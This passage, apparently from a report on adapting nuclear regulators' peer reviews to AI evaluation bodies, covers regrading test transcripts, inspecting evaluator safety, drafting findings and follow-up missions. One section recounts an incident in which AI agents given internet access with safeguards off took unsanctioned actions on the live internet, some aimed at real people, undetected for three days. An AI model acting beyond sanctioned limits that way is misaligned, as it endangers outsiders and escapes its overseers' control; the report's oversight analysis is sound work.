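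A visiting team could learn a lot by repeating a sample of the host's tests. The easiest way is to mark stored transcripts again, which doesn't require access to the model. If human reviewers disagreed with the original marks on 20 of 100 randomly chosen transcripts, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 28%. The team should also check the direction of the errors, because errors that all made the model look safer would be much more serious than errors that cancelled out.

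Transcripts also show why a model failed. In the joint exercise, a simulated search tool did not accept a common search format, but agents kept using that format. The scores alone could have made a faulty tool look like a weakness in the model.

Rerunning the tests takes more care. If a model solves a task half the time, two competent teams that each try once will get different results half the time. The third exercise suggests at least five attempts per task, at the temperature the host used. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance on test methods, advises evaluators to always use the same marking when comparing results, but to let prompts vary if they want to know the most a model can do. Reviewers could therefore repeat the host's test exactly, then try their own prompts with the same marking. A much higher score with the reviewers' prompts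 would suggest that the host had underestimated the model.

### Inspecting the evaluator's own safety

IRRS reviewers can leave inspecting the plant to the regulator because the regulator doesn't operate it. An AI evaluation body runs powerful models itself, sometimes with their safeguards off, and can cause an accident during a test, so its reviewers need to inspect its laboratory as well as its paperwork.

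The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had such an incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute has found no evidence of resulting harm. The agents did not break out of their test environment, since the internet connection was already open.

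AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits.

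AISI deserves credit for publishing these failings itself, but its report is still a self-assessment. Scientific American's news story *AI agents went rogue again* relies on the same report. AISI planned an independent review by METR and was still settling its scope in August. It also promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended.

A peer review could test whether such promises have become practice. Reviewers would ask who approved internet access for a particular evaluation, why, and when that person last reconsidered it. They could then ask for a drill in which staff run a harmless program that tries to reach a forbidden address. The attempt should fail, an alert should appear, and someone with authority to stop the test should act on it. The drill would reveal problems that a written policy probably would not, such as alerts going to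 an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

Reading a few logs would be a poor substitute for a drill. If reviewers had picked five of AISI's 122 runs at random, they would have had about a 35% chance of including at least one of the ten with unsanctioned actions, and they would have needed 30 runs for a 95% chance. Since agent logs can be very long, reviewers would have to search all of them with software and read a sample themselves, much as AISI did in its own investigation.

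Reviewers from other AI institutes might not have objected to the British set-up beforehand. AISI describes its choices as common practice in tests of advanced models, so a visiting tester may well have made the same choices at their own institute. At least one reviewer should come from outside AI evaluation, for instance from a laboratory that handles dangerous malware, and should ask why the test needs an internet connection.

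### Fitting the work into five days

A team of six could conduct interviews in three pairs during the five-day visit proposed earlier. The IAEA recommends interviewing in pairs because two people take more accurate notes than one.

| When | Pair 1: files and repeated tests | Pair 2: interviews and observation | Pair 3: containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Choose a finished evaluation from the full list | Interview developers by video | Read the network rules and incident records |
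| Day 1 | Follow the file from the model's arrival to the test plan | Interview the lead testers | Find out who approved internet access and why |
| Day 2 | Mark a sample of transcripts again; start repeating tests | Watch an evaluation in progress | Run the drill |
| Day 3 | Follow the drafts to the final report and the developer's response | Interview junior testers and officials who receive the reports | Search logs for actions outside the test's limits |
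| Day 4 | Compare the new results with the old ones | Ask about contradictions | Check that staff have corrected faults from earlier incidents |
| Day 5 | Agree findings | Agree findings; hold the exit meeting | Agree findings |

The opening meeting should take an hour at most. Reviewers will not have time to build new tests in five days, and large tests may need more computing time than the visit allows, so the first pair should choose a few tasks on which the host's conclusion depends.

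### Evidence that reviewers may not get

Developers will want to protect trade secrets, such as how a model works or what an unreleased version can do. Reviewers can often work from records with these details removed, which still let them check when the testers wrote their plan and whether the report matches the results. Judging whether the testers got the most out of the model is harder, because reviewers need to see settings and prompts that the developer may want to hide. They could read these on the evaluation body's premises and take no copies.

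A voluntary access agreement may also let the developer withdraw the model before the review. The public version, with its filters on, is not a reliable replacement. New agreements should require the developer to keep the tested version available to the body for a fixed period, perhaps a year. Without this access, reviewers can regrade old transcripts but cannot find out what a better prompt would have produced.

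Reviewers also cannot compel a developer to give an interview. A developer may refuse only because its lawyers are cautious, and one that agrees may praise a lenient tester or attack a strict one. Reviewers should speak to several developers and ask each for examples to check against the files.

Only the cleared reviewers can read the files on classified tests, but the body could run the same procedure on a harmless subject in front of the whole team. For example, staff could test whether a model can explain how to make an ordinary industrial chemical, and the team would see how they choose prompts, mark answers and record changes. At least one cleared reviewer has to be an expert in the weapon concerned, because this demonstration would not show whether the classified questions are good.

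IRRS reviewers note evidence they requested but did not receive. An AI review team should also record who refused it and why. If a developer refused, the government may need to negotiate a better access agreement. If the evaluation body withheld a file it was free to share, the reviewers should ask for more files from the same testing team before they leave.

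## Writing findings and reading what they show about capacity

By the end of the first week, IRRS reviewers have notes on many small faults and strengths. To turn a note into a finding, they must tie it to a passage in an IAEA standard and name the organisation that should make any change needed. These rules leave much to judgement, so readers assessing a regulator's capacity need to look at the evidence behind each finding.

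### From an observation to a finding

The team puts each finding in a box with three fields. The first states the facts, the second quotes the standard, and the third gives the recommendation, suggestion or good practice. The evidence is in the text around the box.

A recommendation names the responsible party and uses "should", as in "the government should", while a suggestion uses "should consider". With a suggestion, the team is asking for a decision rather than a result, so a host that studies it and rejects it for good reasons has done what the team asked. Mission reports use "should" differently from the standards themselves. In a report, it means that the host has not fully met a requirement that the standards express with "shall".

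The team leader checks that each recommendation and suggestion is specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and timely. If a recommendation is urgent or may take years to carry out, the IAEA wants the team to add interim goals. If the same problem turns up in several areas, the team writes one finding in the area where the problem matters most and refers to that finding in the others.

Reviewers also have to cite a standard for each good practice. They mention lesser strengths only in the text. In Lithuania, for example, they praised a regulator's database that draws on national registers and shows when a licence holder has gone bankrupt or changed its management. They called this good performance but did not list it as a good practice.

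### One finding from Lithuania

Lithuania no longer generates nuclear power and is dismantling its two reactors at Ignalina. VATESI regulates the nuclear sites, and the Radiation Protection Centre (RSC) regulates radiation elsewhere, including in hospitals and industry. Twelve experts from 12 countries reviewed both regulators in May 2026. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Republic of Lithuania* (2026) contains five recommendations, eight suggestions and two good practices.

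One of the suggestions concerns VATESI's expertise in the transport of radioactive material.

| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | VATESI has no proper process for developing and maintaining its staff's skills in transport. |
| Basis | GSR Part 1, Requirement 18, paragraph 4.13: the regulatory body shall have a process to develop and maintain the skills of its staff. |
| Responsible party | VATESI |
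| Request | Consider establishing such a process for transport. |

In the surrounding text, the team worried that VATESI might not have the expertise to check future shipments of radioactive material. Lithuania now has fewer than fifty shipments a year, and the team judged that VATESI's present staff know enough to deal with them. But spent fuel and waste stored at Ignalina may have to move to another site. Lithuania expects to open a deep repository for them by the late 2060s, so a later generation of staff will probably check some of those shipments.

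The wording of the request is weaker than the reasoning behind it, because VATESI could write a two-page training procedure and call it a proper process. The team could instead have asked for a plan showing who will replace each transport specialist and what training the successor needs.

### When an unmet "shall" leads to a suggestion

The transport finding doesn't seem to follow the IAEA's rule that an unmet requirement leads to a recommendation. The standard requires a process, and the team found that VATESI had no proper one. The reviewers did not explain their choice, but they may have reasoned that VATESI meets the requirement overall because it has general procedures for training and workforce planning.

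Another suggestion is harder to justify. RSC takes advice from a committee that may include people from research institutes and professional societies. GSR Part 1 requires arrangements to ensure that a regulator's advisers have no conflict of interest. According to the finding, RSC has no such arrangements for this committee, but in the text the team wrote only that it was "unable to confirm" that they were in place. The finding is too strong if the reviewers merely lacked evidence, and if RSC had no arrangements, the reviewers' own rules called for a recommendation rather than a suggestion.

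At least seven of the eight Lithuanian suggestions cite a "shall" passage. The IAEA lets reviewers base a suggestion on either a Safety Requirement or a Safety Guide, so these citations aren't necessarily mistakes, but readers can't assume that a suggestion concerns something optional. In an AI review, a team that cites a "shall" criterion but makes only a suggestion should explain in a sentence why the body still meets the criterion.

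A recommendation is not always more important than a suggestion. Under one of the five Lithuanian recommendations, VATESI should require notification and registration of the serial numbers of certain transport packaging. The lack of this requirement is a clear gap in the rules, but Lithuania has so few shipments that the gap may matter less than whether a regulator's advisers have a stake in its decisions.

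### Who may change the draft

Reviewers share their proposed findings with the host's staff as early as they can. The whole team discusses each box, and members who did not take part in the interviews read the draft for errors and contradictions. In Lithuania, the team went through its findings with the host's staff at the start of the second week and then gave the liaison officers a complete draft.

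From that point the host may correct facts, but the findings should stay as they are. The IAEA leaves the final decision on conclusions to the team. After the mission, the liaison officer collects factual comments from all the organisations involved, the coordinator and the team leader assess them, and the team leader approves the final text. The host knows its own laws and procedures better than the reviewers do, so its corrections make the report more accurate. If it could also rewrite the conclusions, the report would be a second self-assessment presented as an outside review.

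Facts and conclusions can be hard to separate. Suppose a team finds that a regulator has no rule on gifts from operators, and the regulator then produces one it adopted three years earlier. The team should withdraw the finding or, if inspectors had never heard of the rule, replace it with a finding that they didn't know about it. A host might also present a disagreement as a correction, for instance by asking the team to change "inspectors missed a third of their visits" to "inspectors prioritised their visits". The new wording could also be true, but it would leave out the missed visits.

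The host has its best chance to soften a finding before the draft is complete. Reviewers have to discuss their findings with the people they are reviewing, and the team leader has to make sure that recommendations to the government are realistic. A ministry could argue that it will never get money for more inspectors. The team might then recommend that it review staffing needs instead, and readers of the final report would not know that the first version was stronger.

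An AI secretariat could deal with this by keeping every version of a finding from the first team discussion onwards, with the reason for each change. It would not have to publish the versions, but a later team could compare them to see whether findings about powerful ministries tended to weaken during the second week.

### Weaknesses that keep coming back

The IAEA reported that in 2024 its IRRS missions and other reviews continued to find that countries needed to strengthen the independence of their regulators, build up the regulators' capacity and competence, and establish safety regulations and licensing processes. Mission reports also included recommendations on leadership, management and safety culture. The agency's overview shows which weaknesses persist but does not give the number of countries that had each one.

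The team that reviewed Lithuania described the country's system as mature and found no significant challenges, but several of its suggestions address milder forms of these problems. The suggestion about RSC's advisers concerns independence, the one about transport skills concerns competence, and two more concern management. VATESI does not properly record a review of an internal document if the review leads to no change, and RSC has not fully defined how it judges whether its inspections work.

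The team also found a gap in coordination. VATESI and RSC have agreed how to work together on subjects such as transport and lost radioactive sources, but they have no formal arrangement for sources usable both inside and outside nuclear facilities. Although GSR Part 1 makes the government responsible for coordination between authorities, the team addressed its suggestion to the two regulators, presumably because they can sign an agreement without waiting for ministers. That was practical in this case, but it would be a poor choice if the regulators disagreed about who was in charge, because only the government could settle that.

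AI evaluation bodies could have all of these weaknesses, and poor coordination may be the most awkward. When one organisation tests a model and another can act on the result, each may assume the other is following up on a warning. Reviewers should send a finding about such a gap to whoever has authority over both organisations.

### What the text reveals about capacity

Readers who go straight to the list of findings in the Lithuanian report would miss some of its most useful evidence about staffing and independence.

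VATESI had filled 55 of its 64 approved posts, leaving 14% vacant, and the team made no finding about this. The vacancies may do no harm, since the country no longer runs a power reactor, or they may be in the subjects where VATESI has the fewest experts. The vacancy rate alone isn't enough to tell. The team gave a better explanation of why VATESI has only one inspector for radiation sources. VATESI has issued only one licence and one registration for their use, and other trained staff can take over if the inspector is away.

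Staffing was a larger concern in an earlier review. According to VATESI's *International Reviews*, a previous IRRS team recommended a comprehensive assessment of the staff needed for safety. By 2026 VATESI had a written procedure for evaluating its staffing needs, under which division heads monitor their employees' workload. To know whether the procedure works, a reader would have to find out what happened when a division head reported too much work.

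The text also shows a possible weakness in the regulators' independence. Lithuanian civil servants may not work for a company within a year of supervising it. The regulators also employ people on ordinary contracts, and the team noted that no procedure prevents these employees from going straight to a company they helped to regulate, but it issued no finding on this. AI evaluation bodies would need to examine the same point, because a rule that applies only to permanent officials could leave out researchers on short contracts.

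The Ministry of Health funds RSC and also finances hospitals that RSC regulates. The reviewers accepted this because the two funding streams are strictly separate and only the minister is responsible for both. That is a reasonable reading of the budget, but the minister is also the person best placed to press RSC to be lenient with a hospital. To find out whether this happens, a reviewer would have to look at RSC decisions that were expensive for a hospital and ask whether the ministry intervened.

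RSC also charges a fee to measure the radiation doses of about 2,600 of the country's 6,000 radiation workers, and it checks whether employers monitor their workers properly. It could therefore end up inspecting its own paid work. To prevent this, it keeps the measurement service organisationally separate from its inspectors and periodically assesses the risk to their impartiality. An AI evaluation body that sold testing services to developers would need at least as much separation.

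The same requirements raise different questions in China, which hosted its mission in 2025 and has a growing nuclear industry. A regulator there could fill every approved post and still fall behind, because it needs staff trained to review designs before companies submit them and trained inspectors before new plants start up. The review team would learn little from the regulator's vacancy rate. It would learn more by comparing recruitment with the construction schedule and checking whether experienced staff still had time to train new ones.

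AI testers are closer to the Chinese case than to the Lithuanian one. A body with 20 testers may be fully staffed in January and badly short of people by December if developers release twice as many models or each test takes twice as long. A finding on staffing should therefore state which workload the reviewers assumed.

The IAEA's internal regulator, which a team reviewed in 2024, oversees radiation safety inside the organisation it belongs to, so no national government can guarantee its budget or protect it from pressure. Recommendations on its resources or independence have to go to the agency's leadership, which is also responsible for the work the regulator oversees. A reader should look for evidence that the regulator can stop unsafe work in the agency's laboratories and take a dispute above the manager concerned. An AI evaluation body inside a ministry that promotes AI would be in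 a similar position, and reviewers should ask who would support it if a test result threatened one of the ministry's projects.

### Rules, practice and safety

A finding may concern the written rules, what people do in practice, or the effect on safety. Progress at one of these levels doesn't guarantee progress at the next. The table sorts four of the IAEA's findings on Lithuania by level.

| Subject | Rules on paper | Practice | Evidence of an effect |
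|---|---|---|---|
| Transport skills at VATESI | No proper process for maintaining them | Present staff have enough expertise | None given |
| Lessons from past inspections at RSC | No defined method for evaluating results | Staff consider the previous year's results when they plan inspections | None given |
| Conflicts of interest among RSC's advisers | Team could not confirm any arrangements | No example of biased advice | None given |
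| Public information from RSC | Written process and communication plans | A campaign reached half a million people | A later survey found greater knowledge of radiation |

For both transport and inspection, practice was better than the documentation. Such findings matter when staff who know what to do have left, though they can look pedantic. Good rules that nobody follows are usually more dangerous and harder for visitors to discover.

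The five recommendations to Lithuania deal mostly with rules. Three concern missing requirements, provisions or guides. The fourth is that RSC should change its criteria so that emergency workers who may receive more than 50 millisieverts do so voluntarily. The fifth is more practical: VATESI should ensure that nuclear operators test all their emergency functions in exercises, and should judge some of those exercises against criteria set beforehand.

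Only the finding on public information includes a measured result. RSC ran a campaign on television, radio, newspapers and social media in 2024, and a 2025 survey showed that people knew more about radiation and emergencies than before. The team classed this as a good practice, though knowing more does not necessarily make people safer.

The other good practice has less support. Lithuania's economy ministry scores supervisory authorities on matters such as the quality of their supervision, how well they match supervision to risk, and how far they reduce the burden on business. Both regulators got high scores in 2024. The standard the team cited requires governments to adopt laws and establish an independent regulator, but the quoted passage does not mention scoring. The team offered no evidence that the scores had improved safety, and a regulator could raise its score for reducing burdens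 by dropping a useful inspection. In an AI review, a team should have to show what a good practice achieved and how it differs from what other bodies do.

The Lithuanian report does contain direct evidence about safety. In 2024, discharges from Ignalina gave the most exposed member of the public an estimated dose of 5.2 microsieverts, about 2% of the planning limit. This low dose is difficult to credit to the regulators, because the operator's work and the permanent shutdown of the reactors also help to explain it.

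The effect of an AI evaluation body would be even harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Reviewers could instead check how well its conclusions hold up. If the body reported that five models could not complete a certain kind of cyberattack, and outside researchers got two of them to do it within a month of release, the body would need to explain the difference. The researchers may have used better tools than were available during the test. If they used ordinary prompts, the body probably stopped testing too early. A body could keep a list of such cases and give it to reviewers with its self-assessment.

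### Why the number of findings cannot rank countries

The IAEA warns at the front of the Lithuanian report that the number of findings is "in no way a measure" of the state of a country's safety infrastructure. It tells readers not to compare the numbers between countries.

The Lithuanian and American reviews show why.

| | Lithuania, 2026 | United States, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 5 | 2 |
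| Suggestions | 8 | 20 |
| Good practices | 2 | 25 |
| Scope | All regulated facilities and activities | Operating power reactors |

The United States received fewer recommendations and more good practices, while Lithuania received fewer suggestions and fewer criticisms in total. These counts don't show which country regulates better. The team reviewing the United States did not examine hospitals or radioactive waste, and the team reviewing Lithuania had no operating power reactors to consider. The missions were also 16 years apart, with different reviewers and different editions of the standards.

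Even with the same scope, the counts would depend on how a team divides its findings. Reviewers who discover poor record-keeping in licensing, inspection and enforcement can write one finding about records or three separate ones. The IAEA prefers one, to avoid repetition, so a single finding may cover either a missing form or a fault throughout the organisation. The counts also depend on how the team classifies each finding. If the Lithuanian team had treated the findings on transport skills and advisers as recommendations, the country would have had seven recommendations and six suggestions, with no change in how it regulates.

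The host's preparation can also affect the total. VATESI had already planned to amend its worker protection rules and extend a procedure to cover transport approvals. The reviewers noted both plans in the text but made no finding about either. Another team might have recommended that VATESI carry them out. A ranking would also give hosts a reason to dispute every finding and conceal weaknesses.

Counts are more useful when they help locate a problem. All five recommendations to Lithuania fall under two modules, with three under regulations and guides and two under emergency preparedness. From this the government can see where the clearest departures from the standards are, but can learn little about how important they are.

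Counts of findings across many missions can help the people who write the standards. For a workshop in Moscow in December 2014, the IAEA prepared two analyses of missions from 2006 to 2013, one on countries with operating nuclear power plants and the other on radiation safety. Separating the two makes sense because a problem common among reactor regulators might never arise in a country that uses radiation only in medicine.

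An AI secretariat could count how many bodies fell short of each criterion. If 12 of the first 15 reviews found no rule on staff who leave to join developers, the network should probably write a model rule, or check whether its criterion was unrealistic. It should not conclude that 80% of all AI evaluation bodies lack such a rule, because bodies that volunteer for a review may be better run than the rest, or may have volunteered because they knew they had problems.

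### Two model findings for an AI evaluation body

The findings below are examples for an imaginary body. The recommendation uses the draft staffing criterion proposed earlier, and the suggestion uses the international network's guidance on automated tests.

| Field | Illustrative recommendation | Illustrative suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The body employs one biologist and has funding for a second, but has not advertised the post. No biologist reviewed two of its last six conclusions about biological weapons. | Software marks the body's tests in five languages. Staff compare a sample of its marks with human judgement in English only. |
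| Basis | The body shall employ enough competent people for the number, type and risk of the models it has to evaluate. | Evaluators should check automatic grading against human judgement. |
| Finding | The body should appoint a second biologist who is qualified to review conclusions about biological weapons. | The body should consider having two speakers of each of the other four languages mark 50 randomly chosen transcripts before it reports results in that language. |
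| Interim goal | Until the new biologist starts, an outside biologist reviews every such conclusion before it goes to ministers. | None |

A vague version of the recommendation might read "Expertise in biology should be strengthened". It doesn't say who should act, so the body and the ministry could each wait for the other. Sending a software engineer on a short biology course would arguably satisfy it. A follow-up team would have no agreed way to decide whether the body had done enough, and ministers could meanwhile keep receiving conclusions that no biologist had read.

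The recommendation goes to the body because, as the observation also shows, the body has the money and has not used it. If the ministry had refused to pay for a second biologist, the same recommendation would be unfair and probably useless. The team would instead need to address the ministry and cite a government duty to fund the body adequately. The draft criteria do not yet include such a duty, so anyone turning them into a standard should add one.

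The suggestion would fail if it read "The body should consider improving its quality assurance", because almost any organisation could reply that it is always considering this. The specific version gives the body something to accept or reject. If two people each marked 50 transcripts in each of four languages, the 400 readings would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. The body might decide that finding out whether its software misses harmful answers in Japanese or Swahili is worth that time. It might instead propose a method that takes less staff time, such as asking institutes whose staff speak those languages to do the marking. Either answer would satisfy "should consider", provided the body gave its reasons in writing.

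## Publishing the report and checking progress

A host receives the final IRRS report before the public does and can ask the IAEA to keep it restricted. The host also decides when to request the follow-up mission, which checks what the host has done about each finding.

### The 90-day rule

For the first 90 days after the IAEA sends out the final report, only the host, the review team and relevant IAEA staff may read it, unless the host allows others to. The IAEA encourages hosts to publish the report. If a host has not done so after 90 days, the IAEA releases it unless the host has asked it not to. The host doesn't have to give a reason, and the rule doesn't require the IAEA to announce the objection.

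There appears to be no official figure for the share of reports that are public. A reader could estimate it by comparing the IAEA's list of missions with the reports posted on its website and on national regulators' websites. Recent reports on Latvia, Lithuania, Spain and the United Kingdom are all public, but four European examples are weak evidence of practice elsewhere.

### What the press release leaves out

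The IAEA issues a press release right after the exit meeting, when the report is still a draft. Japan's final report arrived three months after its 2026 mission ended. On that timetable, a host that held the report for the full 90 days would leave the public with little more than the press release for almost six months after the visit.

A press officer writes the press release from the report's executive summary. The IAEA's guidelines call for this summary to credit the host for its preparation, for the problems it had already found, and for its good practices. They do not call for the team to name the most serious weakness, although teams sometimes do.

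The UK's follow-up in January 2024 shows how a press release can weaken a report's criticism. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) states in its executive summary that a failure to recruit and keep specialists had reduced the ability of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and Healthcare Improvement Scotland to carry out their mandate. The IAEA's press release mentioned the problem and the review team's call for pay reform, but it referred to "an impact on the regulatory processes of some bodies", so readers could not tell which authorities were struggling.

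The hosts reported the results more selectively. *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024), from the nuclear regulator ONR, reported that the team had closed all seven recommendations that concerned ONR. This was accurate, but the staffing trouble was at other authorities. The UK government's official response, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow up mission 2024* (2024), describes four good performances and six achievements one by one. Its only detail about the four new recommendations is that three concern resourcing, and it does not mention pay.

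News outlets can also introduce errors. After Spain's 2025 follow-up, the team reported that every finding it had reviewed was either fully closed or closed on the basis of progress and confidence. The American Nuclear Society's *Spain continues improvements in nuclear and radiation safety* kept that distinction. Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework* reported that Spain had fully implemented the recommendations, which the team had not claimed.

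### How a follow-up reaches its verdicts

A follow-up takes at least nine months to prepare. The host reports on the status of each finding and sends the team its updated action plan two months before the visit. The IAEA prefers to send some of the original reviewers, because they know what they meant by each recommendation.

The team is small and the visit is short. In Latvia in October 2024, five experts (one working remotely) and two IAEA staff reviewed 35 findings. Their programme allowed about 11 hours of interviews in parallel groups on Monday and Tuesday, and they drafted the report on Wednesday.

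The team gives each finding one of three verdicts:

- Open: the host still has substantial work to do.
- Closed on confidence: the host has not finished, but the team is satisfied with its progress and expects it to finish within a reasonable time.
- Closed: the host has done what the team asked, or has considered it in the case of a suggestion.

A team can also issue new recommendations and suggestions, and close or amend a finding that no longer applies, for example because the government has abolished the authority concerned.

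For subjects the first team covered, the follow-up team has to use the standards in force at the first mission. If the IAEA has since published a stricter version, the team may encourage the host to adopt it but should not judge the host against it. Without this rule, a host could spend three years meeting a recommendation and then fail because the standard had changed a month before the visit. Readers also could not tell whether a recommendation was still open because the host had done nothing or because the standard had changed.

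The drawback is that a host can satisfy an outdated standard. In 2019, reviewers recommended that Latvia align its transport rules with international ones, citing the 2018 edition of the IAEA's transport regulations. Latvia plans to draft its new rules in 2026 and 2027, but the IAEA published the next edition in December 2025. A later team that applied the rule strictly could close the recommendation even if Latvia copied the 2018 edition. The 2024 team anticipated a problem like this and advised Latvia to look for a way to keep its rules consistent with the international ones as they change.

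### Latvia's closure rate

Latvia has no nuclear power plants. Its regulator, the Radiation Safety Centre, oversees hospitals, industry, a radioactive waste repository and a research reactor awaiting decommissioning. The first IRRS team made 23 recommendations and 12 suggestions in October 2019. The table counts the verdicts in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Republic of Latvia* (2024) and sorts them by who had to act.

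| Addressed to | Closed | Closed on confidence | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator alone | 13 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| The government, alone or with the regulator | 9 | 4 | 8 | 21 |
| All findings | 22 | 5 | 8 | 35 |

The closure rate depends on how one treats the middle category:

- With confidence closures: (22 + 5) ÷ 35 = 77%.
- Without them: 22 ÷ 35 = 63%.

The difference is larger for recommendations alone, where the rate is 74% (17 of 23) with confidence closures and 52% (12 of 23) without them. In the executive summary, the team gave only the higher number and described all 17 recommendations as "already" adequately addressed, although Latvia had not finished work on five of them.

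Four of those five depended on a single draft regulation on medical exposure to radiation, which was in the final stage of approval by the Cabinet of Ministers. The team expected the Cabinet to adopt it in 2025. A draft regulation on emergencies was also due for approval in 2025, but it still needed public consultation and review by other ministries, so the team left the recommendation that depended on it open. Treating the two drafts differently is reasonable, but it relies on a forecast of what ministers will do. If Latvia follows the ten-year cycle, no IRRS team will check that forecast until about 2029.

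The percentages also don't show how few decisions they depended on. All eight open findings required changes to just four regulations, and four of the eight concerned the same one, on radioactive waste. If the government had amended that regulation before the visit, the closure rate would have been 31 out of 35, or 89%, instead of 77%.

Loose wording can make it hard for a later team to check whether a recommendation has been met, as happened in Latvia. In 2019, the reviewers observed that Latvia did not require instructions at the entrances to areas with controlled radiation exposure, but their recommendation asked for rules on protective equipment, monitoring, storage and washing facilities. The 2024 team left the recommendation open because rules on displaying instructions were still missing. It did not say whether Latvia had dealt with the items listed in the recommendation.

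### Who has to act

The Latvian regulator could deal with its own 14 findings by writing procedures, training staff and publishing guides, and the team closed all of them. The team closed nine of the government's 21 findings outright.

The delay in Latvia was mainly in cabinet regulations rather than in parliament. Parliament amended the nuclear safety law in 2024, which allowed the team to close several recommendations. The regulator drafts many of the cabinet regulations itself, and a small regulator may need years to draft several sets of technical rules, even if ministers support them.

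In the UK, the 2019 team found that HSE, which regulates radiation at many workplaces, could not inspect them often enough, and recommended that it employ more inspectors. HSE's management approved money to increase its specialist radiation inspectors from five to nine. HSE ran six recruitment campaigns but could not attract enough suitable applicants because of the pay. In January 2024 it still had five specialists, two of whom were in training, and the team left the recommendation open.

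The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) had a similar problem but received a better verdict. In 2019 its radioactive substances unit was 35% understaffed, and the review team recommended a competence framework, a training plan and a human resources plan. By 2024 SEPA had the framework and a directory of training courses, but it had no human resources plan and 25% of the unit's posts were vacant. It had reduced its workload to match its staffing, but told the team that this could not go on for long. It also avoided using consultants for its core work, because its staff might leave to become better-paid consultants. The team closed the recommendation on confidence.

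The two verdicts differ largely because the first team had asked for different things. It asked HSE to increase the number of inspectors, which anyone can count, but it asked SEPA to develop plans, so reviewers could give SEPA credit for drafting them while a quarter of its posts were vacant. A recommendation about staffing should therefore specify the work the authority must be able to do, such as inspecting every high-risk site once every two years.

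Neither authority can easily solve a pay problem by itself if the government sets pay for the whole civil service. The team discussed this with British officials and described a country whose regulator compares its salaries with industry's and sets its own pay. The team then recommended pay reform where authorities needed it to carry out their legal duties. The UK government promised to report on the new and open recommendations at its next IRRS mission but set no date. That promise does not cover recommendations closed on confidence, so the government might not report on SEPA's staffing.

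In 2015, the review team recommended that India's government establish the independence of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in law. The board had operated under a government order since 1983, and it still had no statutory basis when a follow-up team arrived in 2022. In December 2025, parliament passed the SHANTI Act, a new nuclear law that gives the board that basis.

The act settles the board's legal status but leaves open whether the board is independent in practice. The Atomic Energy Commission sets up the committee that proposes the board's members, and the commission's chairman also heads the government department that develops nuclear power. A future team would need to look at whom the committee proposes and what happens when the board makes a decision the department dislikes.

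### Late follow-ups

The IAEA warns that a follow-up may be less effective more than four years after the first mission. Three recent ones took longer.

| | United Kingdom | Latvia | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mission | October 2019 | October 2019 | October 2018 |
| Formal request for follow-up | May 2021 | January 2022 | July 2023 |
| Follow-up began | January 2024 | October 2024 | January 2025 |
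| Interval between missions | 4 years 3 months | 5 years | 6 years 3 months |
| Findings closed, including on confidence | 29 of 43 (67%) | 27 of 35 (77%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

The UK and Latvia asked for a follow-up visit within the four years, then waited more than two and a half years for it. The pandemic may explain part of that delay. Spain did not ask until four years and nine months after its initial mission. It had been faster in the previous cycle, with a mission in 2008 and a follow-up in 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Spain has successfully enhanced regulatory framework, says IAEA*.

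Among these three countries, those that waited longer for the follow-up visit closed more of their findings. The group is too small and its problems too varied to establish a pattern, but the effect is plausible because a host that postpones the visit has more time to finish. Anyone comparing closure rates should first check how long each country had.

Spain's perfect score may include closures on confidence, because the summary of the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Spain* (2025) does not separate them from full closures. The score also excludes one recommendation, on the national plan for radioactive waste, which the team left to a separate IAEA review of waste management. A Spanish official later told Nuclear Engineering International that the waste review had closed all five of its recommendations and both suggestions.

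Of the five countries, only Belgium had its latest follow-up on the recommended timetable. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium’s Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety*, a copy of the IAEA's press release, describes a five-day follow-up in March 2026 to its 2023 mission. India's follow-up came about seven years after its first mission.

That is not a fair sample of all hosts, and it leaves out countries that never had a follow-up. The IAEA's total of 149 missions by the end of 2024 combines first and follow-up missions, so it does not show how many countries stopped after the first. The agency could publish a list of first missions with the date of each follow-up, noting where none has taken place. This would put some pressure on hosts that delay without revealing anything confidential.

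### What a closed finding proves

In Latvia, the review team closed many findings on the basis of documents. Six findings concerned the regulator's management system, and the team closed all six because the regulator had updated a manual in 2024, the year of the visit. The manual now covers topics such as conflicts between safety and security, and independent review before important decisions. The reviewers could confirm that the text existed, but it was only months old, so they had little chance to see whether staff would follow it in a difficult case.

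Some closures had better support. The government had introduced a simple notification procedure for low-risk activities, and the regulator had received about 80 notifications by the end of 2023. The regulator and the fire service had also inspected the waste repository together, although one joint inspection doesn't show that they work together regularly.

In one case, the reviewers relied mainly on what officials told them about practice. Hospitals should make sure that people who comfort a patient during a radiological procedure understand the risk. The regulator's inspection checklist did not ask whether these people had consented, but officials said that inspectors always raised it. The reviewers closed the recommendation on the basis of confidence. They could have asked for five recent inspection records and checked whether inspectors had recorded an answer about consent.

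Reviewers can also close a recommendation before the problem behind it is solved. In the UK, the follow-up team closed one about planning zones around nuclear sites because a new suggestion replaced it. The government had explained how its zones differed from the IAEA's, as the first team had asked, but the reviewers still worried that protection could come too late in the most severe accidents. Overall, the team closed 19 of the UK's 24 original recommendations but made four new ones, leaving nine outstanding.

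### Whether the review caused the reform

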